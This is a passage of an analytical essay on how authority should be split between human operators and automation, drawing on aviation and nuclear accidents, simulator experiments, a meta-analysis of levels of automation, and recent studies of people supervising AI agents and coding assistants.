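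People can easily overestimate p. Suppose that a detector catches 99 per cent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe situations, and that one situation in a thousand is dangerous. In 100,000 situations it will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so p is only about 0.09. Although this detector is 99 per cent accurate, it still should not overrule the operator in the original example.

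Unforeseen events matter in this calculation mainly because they lower p. Designers estimate an alarm's reliability from the situations they thought to test, and in a new situation the same sensor reading may mean something else. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) argue in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* that an autonomous ship that cannot even bring itself to a safe state is by definition in a situation its engineers did not envisage, and that it may end up working against the people trying to rescue it. The machine cannot easily allow for this, because it would have to detect that its own estimate of p no longer applies. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports the engineer's complaint that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their limits and call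 for help.

This is the best argument for letting operators overrule the machine, but an unforeseen event can confuse the operator too. If it lowers p from 0.9 to 0.3 and h from 0.6 to 0.1, the comparison is 27 against 7, and the machine should still act even though most of its alarms are false. The comparison favours the operator only if the event reduces the machine's reliability much more than the operator's. Some unforeseen events also don't lower p. Like the thermostat, an alarm that measures an aircraft's height and path can correctly warn of a hillside ahead without identifying why the aircraft is flying towards it.

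### Authority that changes from second to second

Whether the pilot or the computer should decide can change during a single take-off. If an engine fails on the runway, the rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and to continue if it has reached V1. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Using a probability model published in 2000, Inagaki proved that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if there is a chance that the pilot will hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

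The proof depends on the model's assumptions about how pilots behave, and better displays might improve that behavior. When a cockpit displays "Engine failure", the pilot has to work out whether to stop, which is right before V1, or go, which is right after it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead, and concluded that pilots could keep the decision throughout only if they had direct support of this kind. But when he and two colleagues tested better displays, the displays alone did not improve the accuracy of decisions as much as switching authority did.

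Some arrangements fall between asking permission and simply acting. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a nuclear plant in which a steam-generator tube bursts and someone has to shut off the coolant in a particular pipe. His group compared a computer that waits for approval, one that allows a limited time for a veto, and one that acts and then informs the operator. The version with a veto completed the job fastest on average, while the one that acted first put the least mental load on the operator. Even in this one simulation, the best level of automation depended on whether the designer cared about speed or mental load.

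### Hard and soft limits

A machine can do something the driver has failed to do, as in emergency braking, or stop the driver from doing something, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering, from soft protection, which makes the wheel stiffer but still lets a determined driver turn it. Hard protection prevents the most collisions, for the same reason that automatic braking works better than a warning. Yet in driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against changing lanes. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so they were not reacting to false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant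 to let it block an action they have chosen.

Airliner manufacturers differ on whether the computer should be able to overrule the pilot. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has built hard limits into its fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers translate the pilot's movements of the stick into movements of the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding its permitted load, whatever the pilot does, which engineers call flight-envelope protection. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, which entered service in 1995. The controls become heavier near a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by applying enough force.

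Hard limits let a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to feel for the edge of a stall. Defenders of soft limits argue that in some emergencies it is better to damage the aircraft than to lose it, and they cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull-out that far exceeded the design load and bent the wings, then landed in San Francisco. Supporters of hard limits can reply that such limits might have kept the aircraft from rolling into the dive. Comparing accident rates won't settle the dispute, because the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

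Airbus's computers enforce hard limits only while they have usable data. If the airspeed readings disagree, as they did on Air France 447, the system removes some of the protections and leaves more to the pilots. In terms of the inequality, the designers withdrew the machine's authority when p became doubtful. The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes had no comparable check and acted on a single faulty sensor. The drawback of removing protections is that the crew must do more of the flying just when their instruments are confusing.

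Fighter aircraft provide the clearest case for letting the machine act. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. Inagaki describes an early version that first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does not do so aggressively, the system takes control and flies the escape. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover.

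An unconscious pilot has an h of zero. The system also waits until almost the last moment, which raises p, because by then few pilots would still be heading for the ground on purpose. Waiting also leaves the pilot less time to react, which further strengthens the case for the machine. The pilot can still override it. The designers ranked avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions, since a system that pulled up needlessly during low flying would be dangerous and pilots would switch it off. A count of saves leaves out any needless pull-ups and any extra risks pilots take because they have the system, but it is hard to see what else could have saved the unconscious pilots. The Royal Australian Air Force draws a similar lesson from an autonomous landing system that handled a real emergency after cabin pressurisation failed.

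### The Überlingen collision

A rule can also give a machine's command priority even when the machine cannot carry it out itself. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

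The air traffic controller was working alone, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft.

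German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The rules now say that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Inagaki wrote soon after the accident that pilots had five seconds to begin the manoeuvre but could disregard a command if they were definitely sure it was wrong. TCAS sometimes issues unnecessary commands.

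The case for obeying TCAS rests partly on coordination, as well as on how often its commands are right. Either aircraft could have climbed, as long as the other did not. A pilot who descends when told to climb, even for good reasons, may still collide with the other aircraft, because its crew is relying on both aircraft following their commands. When safety depends on several people coordinating their actions, letting each of them overrule the machine can therefore be worse than having them obey an occasional needless command. The exception for danger to the aircraft lets pilots respond to problems that TCAS does not take into account.

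### Sharing control or taking turns

In the cases so far, either the person or the machine has had final control at any given moment, with soft limits as a partial exception. Sheridan and Verplank said that a person and a computer trade control when they work on the same task at different times, and share control when they work on it at the same time. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, set out a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years. The debate concerns cars in which the steering wheel or pedal pushes gently against the driver's hand or foot, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing and follow or resist it.

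David Abbink argues that drivers should share control with the automation as long as they remain responsible for what happens. People who keep steering stay aware of the traffic and feel where the automation goes wrong. He cites a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over the steering went off it.

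Joost de Winter replies that such a failure, at the worst possible place, is rare, and that a driver who stays involved can still make mistakes. Using another simulator study, of emergency steering to avoid a pedestrian, he calculates how many collisions there would be per 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and into danger in the rest. There would be 10 if it took over completely, 55 if it shared control and pushed the wheel strongly, and 228 if it pushed weakly. Shared control can also encourage people to take more risks. In one study, drivers averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it.

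Both rely mostly on simulators, and each chose a kind of failure that suits his case. Sebastiaan Petermeijer, who takes the middle position, argues that trading works better in simple surroundings, where the car can give plenty of notice before the driver has to take over, and that sharing works better in moderately complex ones, where the automation may fail without notice. This is plausible, but his supporting graph is hypothetical.

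Sharing control also requires the person and the machine to have the same goal. Inagaki describes the Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994. During the approach, the pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the landing, then decided to land anyway without properly cancelling that mode. When he pushed the controls to descend, the autopilot treated his input as a disturbance and countered it, more strongly as he pushed harder. The pilot and the autopilot were controlling the aircraft with opposite goals, and neither had clear priority.

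### Can automation and human control both be high?

Shneiderman puts human control and automation on separate axes and holds that a system can have high levels of both. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano involve high human control and little automation, which is partly why people value them. Airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes have high automation and little human control because nobody could intervene in time. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants both to be high, as with a surgical robot that can let a surgeon make more precise cuts than the surgeon's own hands could.

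The surgical robot shows that automation can increase what a person can do, and high automation is compatible with high human control across a whole job and in most moments of it. But when the person and the machine are about to do opposite things, as when the surgeon starts a cut that the software classifies as dangerous, one of them has to give way, and the robot example doesn't settle which. Shneiderman accepts in practice that the person sometimes should. He warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation, and approves of devices that keep trains from taking curves too fast and drunk drivers from starting their cars.

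Another of his examples is the interlock that prevents pilots from using reverse thrust until sensors in the landing gear detect that the aircraft is on the ground. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a very wet runway. One main wheel touched down well before the other, and for about nine seconds the computers did not register that the aircraft had landed. The reversers stayed locked, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. An override might have helped that crew, but it would also have allowed pilots to use reverse thrust in flight.

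## Laboratory experiments on people who take over from automation

If Bainbridge is right, the chance that the operator acts in time (h) depends on what the operator was doing before the alarm, although h is a fixed number in the inequality for deciding who should act. Experimenters can test Bainbridge's claim by giving people different amounts of control over the same task, making the automation fail and measuring how they cope.

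### Deciding after an expert system fails

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran one of the best-known tests. Students solved car-navigation problems with a simulated expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Some decided alone, while others watched the program decide. In three intermediate conditions, the program recommended an option, acted if the student agreed, or acted unless the student vetoed it. Then the program failed, and the students had to decide without it.

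Students who had relied on more automation took longer to decide after the failure. They also had less situation awareness, Endsley's term for noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that these students had stopped working out the problems themselves and were only taking in the program's answers. Students with intermediate levels of automation kept more awareness than those with full automation. The delay in deciding matters more to a pilot on a runway than to a dispatcher with ten minutes to re-plan.

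Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four problems for out-of-the-loop operators: they miss changes in the process, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the system's state, and forget how to control it by hand. An experiment lasting an hour or two can test the first three but not the fourth, because skills take longer to fade.

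Kaber and Endsley's own experiment used a task more like air traffic control. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Kaber and Endsley divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels of automation by whether the human, the computer or both performed each function. The students worked through four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the students had to take over the whole task from the automation three times, at random moments, for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the experimenters asked the students what was happening.

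While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes at the two levels where they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated strategies together, and Kaber and Endsley suggested that this joint role had overloaded them. The fuller report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), adds that students who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well when the automation failed. So automating the implementation helped most in normal running but made recovery from failure harder. Much of this task consisted of quick, repeated actions, however, and the result may not carry over to work in which deciding takes much longer than acting.

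### Missed failures and complacency

Someone can take over only after noticing that the machine has failed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice such failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

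For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 per cent or about 56 per cent. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants detected about 82 per cent of the malfunctions the routine missed when its rate kept changing, and about 33 per cent when its rate was constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the malfunctions the routine missed, whether its rate was constant or changing.

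The researchers called the effect complacency. Neville Moray and Inagaki later objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks has to look away from each at times, and looking only occasionally at a machine that seldom fails may be the best use of attention. To prove complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look, then show that real operators look less often.

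The objection is sound, but it explains only part of this result. Some of the people with a constant routine had one that missed nearly half the malfunctions, so they had good reason to check often. The changing routine was also no less reliable, on average, than the two constant ones combined. People seem to have stopped checking both because the machine performed well and because its behaviour never changed. Designers could therefore try varying how much a routine does, which can be done without making it worse overall. Bainbridge's suggestion of a short spell of manual control in every shift would also break the monotony.

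Endsley generalised from such findings in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Her "automation conundrum" is that as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point and cites an estimate that people in automated cars often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over. Most of the emergencies in the previous section lasted far less time than that.

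The conundrum is easily mistaken for a claim that better automation makes a work system more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine fails once in 100 hours and its operator misses one failure in ten. The system then suffers an uncorrected failure once in 1,000 hours. If engineers improve the machine so that it fails once in 2,000 hours, the system is safer even if the operator now misses every failure. If they improve it only to once in 500 hours, the system is safer as long as the operator misses fewer than half. In general, the improvement pays when

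new failure rate × new chance of a miss < old failure rate × old chance of a miss.

A modest gain in reliability can therefore make things worse, but a very large one cannot, as long as an uncorrected failure does no more harm than before. It may do more harm, though, because an operator who no longer understands the process may notice it later.

### Following a troubleshooting program or directing it

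People in these experiments either made the decision or did not. Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods (1987), in *Human interaction with an "intelligent" machine*, observed how people use the discretion a machine leaves them. Technicians used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program specified a measurement, the technician took it and typed in the result, and the program chose the next test and eventually named a fault. Its designers had assumed that the technician would collect data and leave the diagnosis to the program.

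The sessions often departed from this plan. Technicians misread an instruction or mistyped a result, a fault behaved in a way the program did not cover, or none of the available answers fit a question. The program continued from whatever it had received and could pursue a mistaken line of diagnosis for a long time. Some technicians kept supplying answers. Others formed their own ideas about the fault, noticed that the program's questions no longer made sense, and steered it back or worked around it. These active technicians solved the problems more successfully.

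This situation fits the argument about unforeseen events better than one in which the computer switches off. The program kept working on a problem that was no longer the one the technician faced, and nothing signalled that somebody should take over. Technicians could notice the mismatch only if they were already thinking about the fault.

Roth and her colleagues did not assign technicians to be active or passive, so those who took charge may have understood the device better to begin with and would then have done better with any program. The study also had only a few participants. It documents step by step how an active technician rescues a session, but it cannot establish how much a passive one would gain from being told to take charge.

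### Measuring the sense of control

An operator's sense of control is harder to measure than the time they take to find a fault. People can rate it on a scale, but their ratings depend on what they think they ought to feel. Psychologists therefore use indirect measures, most often intentional binding.

Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras described the effect in 2002. Volunteers pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They used a fast-moving clock hand to report when they had pressed the key or heard the tone. On average, they placed the key press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier than when either occurred alone, so the perceived interval shrank to about 189 milliseconds. When the experimenters instead used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make the finger twitch, the perceived times of the twitch and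 the tone moved apart by a total of about 58 milliseconds. Many psychologists take a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of having caused the outcome.

Bruno Berberian, Jean-Christophe Sarrazin, Patrick Le Blaye and Patrick Haggard studied people's sense of control when using an autopilot in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Volunteers supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its course to avoid other traffic, at four levels of automation. At the lowest level they detected the conflict, chose the manoeuvre and entered it, while at the highest they watched the computer do everything. After each manoeuvre, feedback told them whether it had worked, and they estimated the time between the command and the feedback.

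The more the computer did, the longer the interval seemed to the volunteers and the less control they reported feeling, so the indirect and direct measures agreed. This supports the claim that automation can reduce the sense of control gradually, as well as when a person loses the controls altogether.

Psychologists still dispute what binding measures. Marc Buehner and others have found that two events can seem closer together in time whenever people believe that one caused the other, even if no one intended anything. In the flight task, volunteers who did less also had less information for judging when the command was given. Berberian and his colleagues did not test whether people with a weaker sense of control respond worse to a failure. That link is plausible but needs separate evidence, since the dispatcher who turned his back on a program he thought fantastic does not seem to have felt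 any lack of control.

### The pooled result

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the task, such as deciding rather than gathering information, or did more within a stage.

The experiments had measured different things, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore used only rank orders. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, and compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

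τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation. If performance after a failure is best with low automation and worst with high, more automation goes with worse performance in all three pairs of levels, so τ is −1. If performance is best with medium automation and worst with high, more automation goes with better performance in one pair and worse performance in the other two, so τ is −0.33. If every increase in automation goes with better performance, τ is +1.

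| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better routine performance and worse recovery when the automation failed. Onnasch and her colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the farther it falls. They also concluded, contrary to what Endsley and Kiris had hoped, that no middle level of automation avoids this tradeoff, since each increase seems to improve routine performance at some risk to recovery.

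The harm grew most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the experiments that spanned this change, the average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they have had to choose what to do. Dispatchers using STEG still make that choice, whereas the British route-setting program makes it for its operators.

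The figure of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, however, because only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis conducted both. The results behind the average of −0.34 also varied. With more automation, recovery got worse in five of the nine experiments, stayed practically the same in three and improved slightly in one. In the ten-level experiment with the coloured boxes, τ was 0.025.

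Ranks also don't show the size of an effect. A τ of −1 may reflect a delay of half a second or a complete inability to take over, so a designer cannot get a value of h from these averages. Onnasch and her colleagues also treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, which pushes τ towards zero in small experiments even if the effect is real.

Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, reports a related result from twelve professional pilots. They tracked a target path and monitored instruments by hand while a computer helped with a weapons task. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. In another, it found and identified the target but left the final decision to the pilot. The pilots responded faster to the instruments when they made that decision, even though full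 automation left them more time to watch. This fits the idea that choosing keeps people alert. But Hancock measured the pilots' performance while the automation was working, so the experiment does not directly test how well people take over from it.

### Licensed operators in realistic simulators

Most people in the pooled experiments were students who had learned an unfamiliar task in a few hours. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argue that results from such people should not guide the design of power stations. They selected the four experiments that had not used students and added their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale replica of a control room. The plant's procedures were automated to one of four degrees.

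| Participants and setting | Routine performance (τ) | After breakdown (τ) | Situation awareness (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their own specialism, commercial simulator | −0.82 | no result | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic laboratory task | 0 | no result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, full simulator | +1 | no result | no result |
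| Licensed nuclear operators, full simulator | 0 | no result | +1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning see little support here for a general prediction. The routine benefit, the firmest finding of the meta-analysis, averages almost zero. With more automation, their own operators performed no better and reported no change in workload, but their situation awareness increased greatly. This may be because an automated procedure relieves a trained crew of ticking off steps, and people who already understand the plant can use the spare attention to watch it, whereas a student who understands only the task on the screen has nothing comparable to watch.

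Yet the table has only one result for performance after a breakdown, the measure that matters most to the instrumental claim. It comes from the experiment with air traffic controllers and is a zero from a rank-based method, which could mean no effect or too few participants. Jamieson and Skraaning published their full study in 2020 as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied with *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. Their objection is fair, because a prediction about how people cope with failure can only be tested with a failure. But the predicted mechanism is a loss of situation awareness, and the nuclear operators gained some, which counts against the theory even without a breakdown.

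The dispute had begun over the broader question of whether levels of automation help predict how people will perform. Kaber, who had helped devise the ten-level scheme, conceded in a position paper that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. He wanted to refine the models and keep using them in the meantime, since designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after some 65 years the concept itself was probably at fault. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

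Practitioners have had mixed experiences with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that wrote explicit levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight-management computer in whatever combination suits the situation, and these combinations cannot be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

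Jamieson and Skraaning argue persuasively that the designer of a control room can't predict how operators will perform from a level number alone. The number leaves out what the operators know, what the display shows and what else they have to do. Jamieson and Skraaning have not shown that experienced operators are immune to being out of the loop, and some writers still treat the trade-off as settled. Johnson (2025), for instance, calls it clear and cites the 2014 meta-analysis. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars, where most of the operators are ordinary drivers, as mixed. Some studies found a less suitable workload than in manual driving, and others found about the same workload.

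### Supervising AI agents and assistants

Experimenters have begun to vary people's control over AI systems in a similar way. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent built on a large language model for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit-card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

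The agents did well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out when necessary. But plausible but flawed plans misled people about how much to trust the agent. Being able to intervene helps little when people don't notice a problem, as was also the case with the passive technicians in 1987. The tasks were short and the money was not real, so people had less reason to check than they would at home.

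In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how delegation affects knowledge. They asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete programming tasks with a code library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which a person supervising such an assistant has to do. The group with the assistant was about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

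Within the assisted group, developers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who let it write everything. This resembles the contrast between active and passive technicians and has the same weakness, because the developers chose how to use the assistant. The comparison between the assisted and unassisted groups is more reliable because developers were assigned to them at random. It supports Bainbridge's view that people learn how a process works by acting on it, but the developers took the quiz on the same day, so it did not measure what they would know after a year.

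### Failures that only the participant does not expect

These experiments have an advantage over accident reports and surveys because they assign participants at random. If chance decides who watches the automation and who steers, and the watchers respond more slowly to the same failure, then watching caused the delay. An accident investigator who finds that a crew responded slowly cannot rule out that the crew was tired, badly trained or unlucky.

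These experiments are limited because the experimenter has to plan the failure in advance. The experimenter chooses when the expert system stops, knows what a good response would be, and usually makes sure that participants can give it, since otherwise there would be nothing to score. The event is unforeseen only to the participant, and a designer who knew as much about it as the experimenter could have programmed the machine to handle it. The results therefore bear on whether people who have kept control are readier to act, which is the last step of the argument from unforeseen events. They don't establish that people can devise a response to an event nobody had thought of.

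Scripted failures also happen too often. Three in ten minutes is reasonable for collecting data from students, but an operator who has waited years for the first failure is in a different and probably worse state of mind. A complete breakdown that returns all control to the person is easy to notice, but a volunteer has no colleagues to ask and no long experience with the plant. Some of these differences make people perform better in the laboratory than at work and others make them perform worse, so nobody can correct a laboratory result for real work by simply adjusting it up or down.

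The technicians with the troubleshooting program came closest to facing a real surprise. The researchers chose the faults, but the mistyped results and unanswerable questions arose during the work, and the program's designers had not provided for them. Experimenters could study more surprises like these by having someone who has never seen the design choose the failures, and by scoring whatever the operators come up with afterwards.

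## What accidents and working systems show

Accidents involve surprises that no experimenter planned. In *Edge Awareness*, Stensson and Jansson reviewed the investigation reports on four cases: a Scandinavian airliner that lost both engines in 1991, a power failure at the Swedish nuclear plant Forsmark in 2006, the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, and the Fukushima disaster of 2011. For each case, they asked whether the crew saw the limit coming and whether they had the means to intervene.

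### Limits and means

A limit, or "performance edge", is a point beyond which the operators lose control of the system. A ship, for example, needs a certain speed for its rudder to steer it. Stensson and Jansson call the ability to sense such a point as it approaches edge awareness. In their scheme, situation awareness concerns the surroundings, system awareness concerns the machine, and edge awareness concerns how the two combine as events develop. Drivers acquire it by handling a vehicle on the road, and Stensson and Jansson argue that no list of readings can replace that involvement. (They also tie it to autonomy in Kant's sense, a claim that accident reports cannot test.)

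| Case | Did the crew see the limit coming? | Did they have the means to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| SAS 751 | No | Yes, they could override the automatic throttles |
| Forsmark | No, the backup power failed silently | Not by design, but they found manual controls that worked |
| Air France 447 | No | In principle, but they had not trained to use them |
| Fukushima | No, they assumed it would not happen | No |

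The answer to the first question is "no" in every case, so it cannot explain why two of the cases ended much better than the others. Stensson and Jansson also say that researchers cannot measure edge awareness the way they measure situation awareness, yet they treat the Air France stall as proof that the crew lacked it. This reasoning is circular unless other evidence shows what the crew knew. Their second question is easier to check against the official reports.

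### Throttles that moved by themselves

SAS flight 751 took off from Stockholm on 27 December 1991 with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off at lift-off and went into the engines, which sit behind the wings on an MD-81. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), the ice did only limited damage to the fan blades. But 25 seconds into the flight the right engine began to surge, meaning the air inside it repeatedly reversed direction with a bang. Pilots can normally stop this by reducing power.

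Instead, the aircraft increased power through a system later named Automatic Thrust Restoration, designed for airlines that cut thrust after take-off to reduce noise. If an engine failed after such a cut, the other might not have enough thrust to keep the aircraft climbing, so the system pushed both throttles forward together. According to *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the designers assumed that more throttle on a failed engine would do no harm. Nobody had foreseen that a surging engine could trigger the system. SAS did not use the noise procedure, and nobody at the airline knew the system existed, although the manufacturer's manuals described it.

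The pilots had full authority over the throttles and could move them by hand at any time or switch off the automatic control with a button on either lever. The captain pulled the right throttle back by about 10 per cent of its travel, but the system had already advanced it by about 7 per cent, so it ended up only 3 per cent below its take-off position. It began to move forward slowly again as soon as he let go. The right engine failed 51 seconds after its first surge. The left failed two seconds later, and the pilots had never noticed that it was surging.

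The Swedish investigators thought that both engines would probably have survived if the crew had reduced power enough on the right one and the left had stayed at its original setting. Stensson and Jansson conclude that ice merely triggered the accident and that the loss of control over the engines caused it. The investigators instead named the airline's inadequate procedures for removing ice as the cause, and listed a thrust system unknown to the pilots and their lack of training as contributing factors. Both accounts are reasonable, since removing either the ice or the extra thrust would probably have prevented the crash, and the choice between them mostly depends on whether one wants to improve de-icing or cockpits.

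Investigators also disagreed about the pilots. In a letter printed with the report, Thomas Haueter of the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that the first officer had recognised a surge and that the operating manual covered the subject. He thought the crew's failure to reduce power had contributed to the accident. But when the Swedish investigators tried the emergency checklist in a simulator, they took about as long to reach its first action as the engines had lasted. After the 1989 crash at Kegworth in England, where a crew had shut down the wrong engine, pilots had also learned not to act in haste.

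The crew did much better once the engines had stopped. An SAS captain travelling as a passenger came into the cockpit, extended the flaps in stages and kept urging the flight's captain to look straight ahead. The checklist lacked adequate instructions on speed and flaps for landing an MD-80 without engine power, so the three pilots had to work out much of the procedure themselves. The aircraft hit trees and broke into three pieces in a field, but all 129 people on board survived. Gliding towards a field is closer to ordinary flying than stopping an engine surge, which may explain why the crew managed only the glide.

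### Flying by hand after the autopilot disconnects

BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), the French investigators' summary of their findings, describes how ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed on the Air France plane. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilots, who had no hidden system working against them, made control inputs that destabilised the flight path and never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it.

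The aircraft was still flyable, and holding a steady attitude and thrust would have kept it safe until the readings returned about a minute later. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. By then only a deliberate dive could have saved it. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

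Observability was poor even between the pilots. The two sidesticks on an A330 are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. Early on, the other copilot told the pilot flying to go back down, but later he urged him to climb. About 47 seconds before the end, the pilot flying remarked that he had been at "maxi nose-up for a while", which probably made the others realise what was happening. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

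Stensson and Jansson blame a design culture that had turned pilots into supervisors of automation at the expense of basic flying. The investigators found that the crew had too little training in handling the aircraft at high altitude, which supports this view. But Stensson and Jansson also claim that the pilots were content to believe the aircraft could not stall and "willingly remained out of the loop". The recording ends with one pilot asking what is happening, which is evidence of confusion more than contentment.

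This crew already had full control authority, so more of it would not have helped. They lacked practice in using it at that altitude, whereas the SAS crew did not know what the machine was doing. Both accidents count against the idea that operators are safe as long as they can override the automation. They are compatible with Bainbridge's argument that authority is worth little without knowledge, current information and skill.

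### Software missing from the manual

The problem of operators not knowing about a system recurred on a larger scale with Boeing's 737 MAX. Its MCAS software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the regulator's agreement. It assumed that if the software misfired, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault, within seconds and switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser.

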